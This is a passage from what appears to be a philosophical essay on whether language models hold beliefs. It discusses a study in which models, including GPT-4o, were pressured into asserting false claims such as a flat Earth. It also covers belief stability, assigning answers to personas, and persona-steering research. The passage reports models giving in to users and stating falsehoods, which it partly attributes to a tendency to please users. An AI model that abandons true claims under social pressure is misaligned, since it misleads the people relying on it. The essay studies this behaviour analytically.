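and across all five claims it is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 0.93. The researchers used the least random sampling setting, so their runs were probably more alike than this assumes. They also tested no peripheral claims for comparison, so a model might protect the shape of the Earth much better than it protects the date of a minor battle and still fail. Nor did they try the same conversations on people.

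Whether a model that gives in has lost a belief depends on what it does next. In one conversation, GPT-4o said that the Earth was flat and explained that horizons are edges and that the Sun moves above us like a lamp. It may have been applying a new belief, but its explanation starts from "If the Earth is flat", and the researchers accept that it could be reasoning from a supposition. A better test would change the subject and ask for the distance from Santiago to Sydney, which is about 11,000 kilometres on the real Earth but more than 25,000 on the usual flat map, with the North Pole at the centre. A model that answered 11,000 would still be treating the Earth as round.

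A tendency to please users is a likely explanation for some of the failures. The researchers asked models to state the false claim plainly, without caveats, as "shared ground", and a model trained to follow instructions could comply whatever it believed about geography. This explains less about the newer models that resisted appeals to friendship and then gave in to philosophical arguments. Those that suspended judgment may have been like a student who admits in a seminar that she can't prove she isn't dreaming, then looks both ways before crossing the road. But the student would normally keep her belief while conceding the argument, and Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this when it gave in.

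That leaves a shallow belief, which the model holds but doesn't maintain under pressure. Under Schwitzgebel's stability condition, giving in counts against the belief, but how much again depends on what we take the believer to be. The trained model is unchanged, and its answer to the next user will still be that the Earth is round. The instance may have lost a belief or may never have held it firmly. If the pressure replaced the assistant with a more agreeable character, then the assistant didn't give in.

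### Fixing the believer in advance

Assigning conflicting answers to different believers could excuse any contradiction, just as assigning them to different fragments could. If a model answered yes to the question about the Moon landings in 70 separate conversations and no in another 30, a tester could assign the 70 to a believer and the 30 to a sceptic. The tester would then have two perfectly consistent subjects, even if the model had chosen its answers at random.

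Smolin and Wilder faced a similar problem. A single hidden number can encode any behaviour if there is no limit on how it relates to the answers, so they restricted that relation. Goldstein and Lederman set a different kind of limit, saying that an interpreter shouldn't divide a system too finely.

The tester could predict that, in the 100 conversations, the sceptic speaks only where a user has asked for one. If users asked for a sceptic in 30 conversations, and only 9 of the 30 noes came from those, the prediction is false, because the sceptic speaks no more often there than elsewhere. If 29 of the noes came from those conversations, the tester can then predict what the model will say about the rocks in each conversation. Success would show that the division follows something real in the model's behaviour, though the sceptic may still be only a role.

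When nobody has asked the model to play a role, the tester needs another sign of who is speaking, and research on personas may provide one. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which researchers had three models play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. In each model, the main difference was between characters like the helpful assistant and characters like ghosts and demons. Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious, and shifted the stored activity from its earlier replies slightly towards the assistant end of this range. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a ghost in the machine every time without the edit and a language model every time with it.

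Before reading each answer, a tester could use a measure like this to record which persona was active, and then count only the answers given under the persona being tested. Beckmann and Butlin call their experiments preliminary, and it isn't yet clear that personas have natural boundaries. If personas blend into one another, the tester has to choose where to divide them, and should make that choice on one set of conversations and test it on another.
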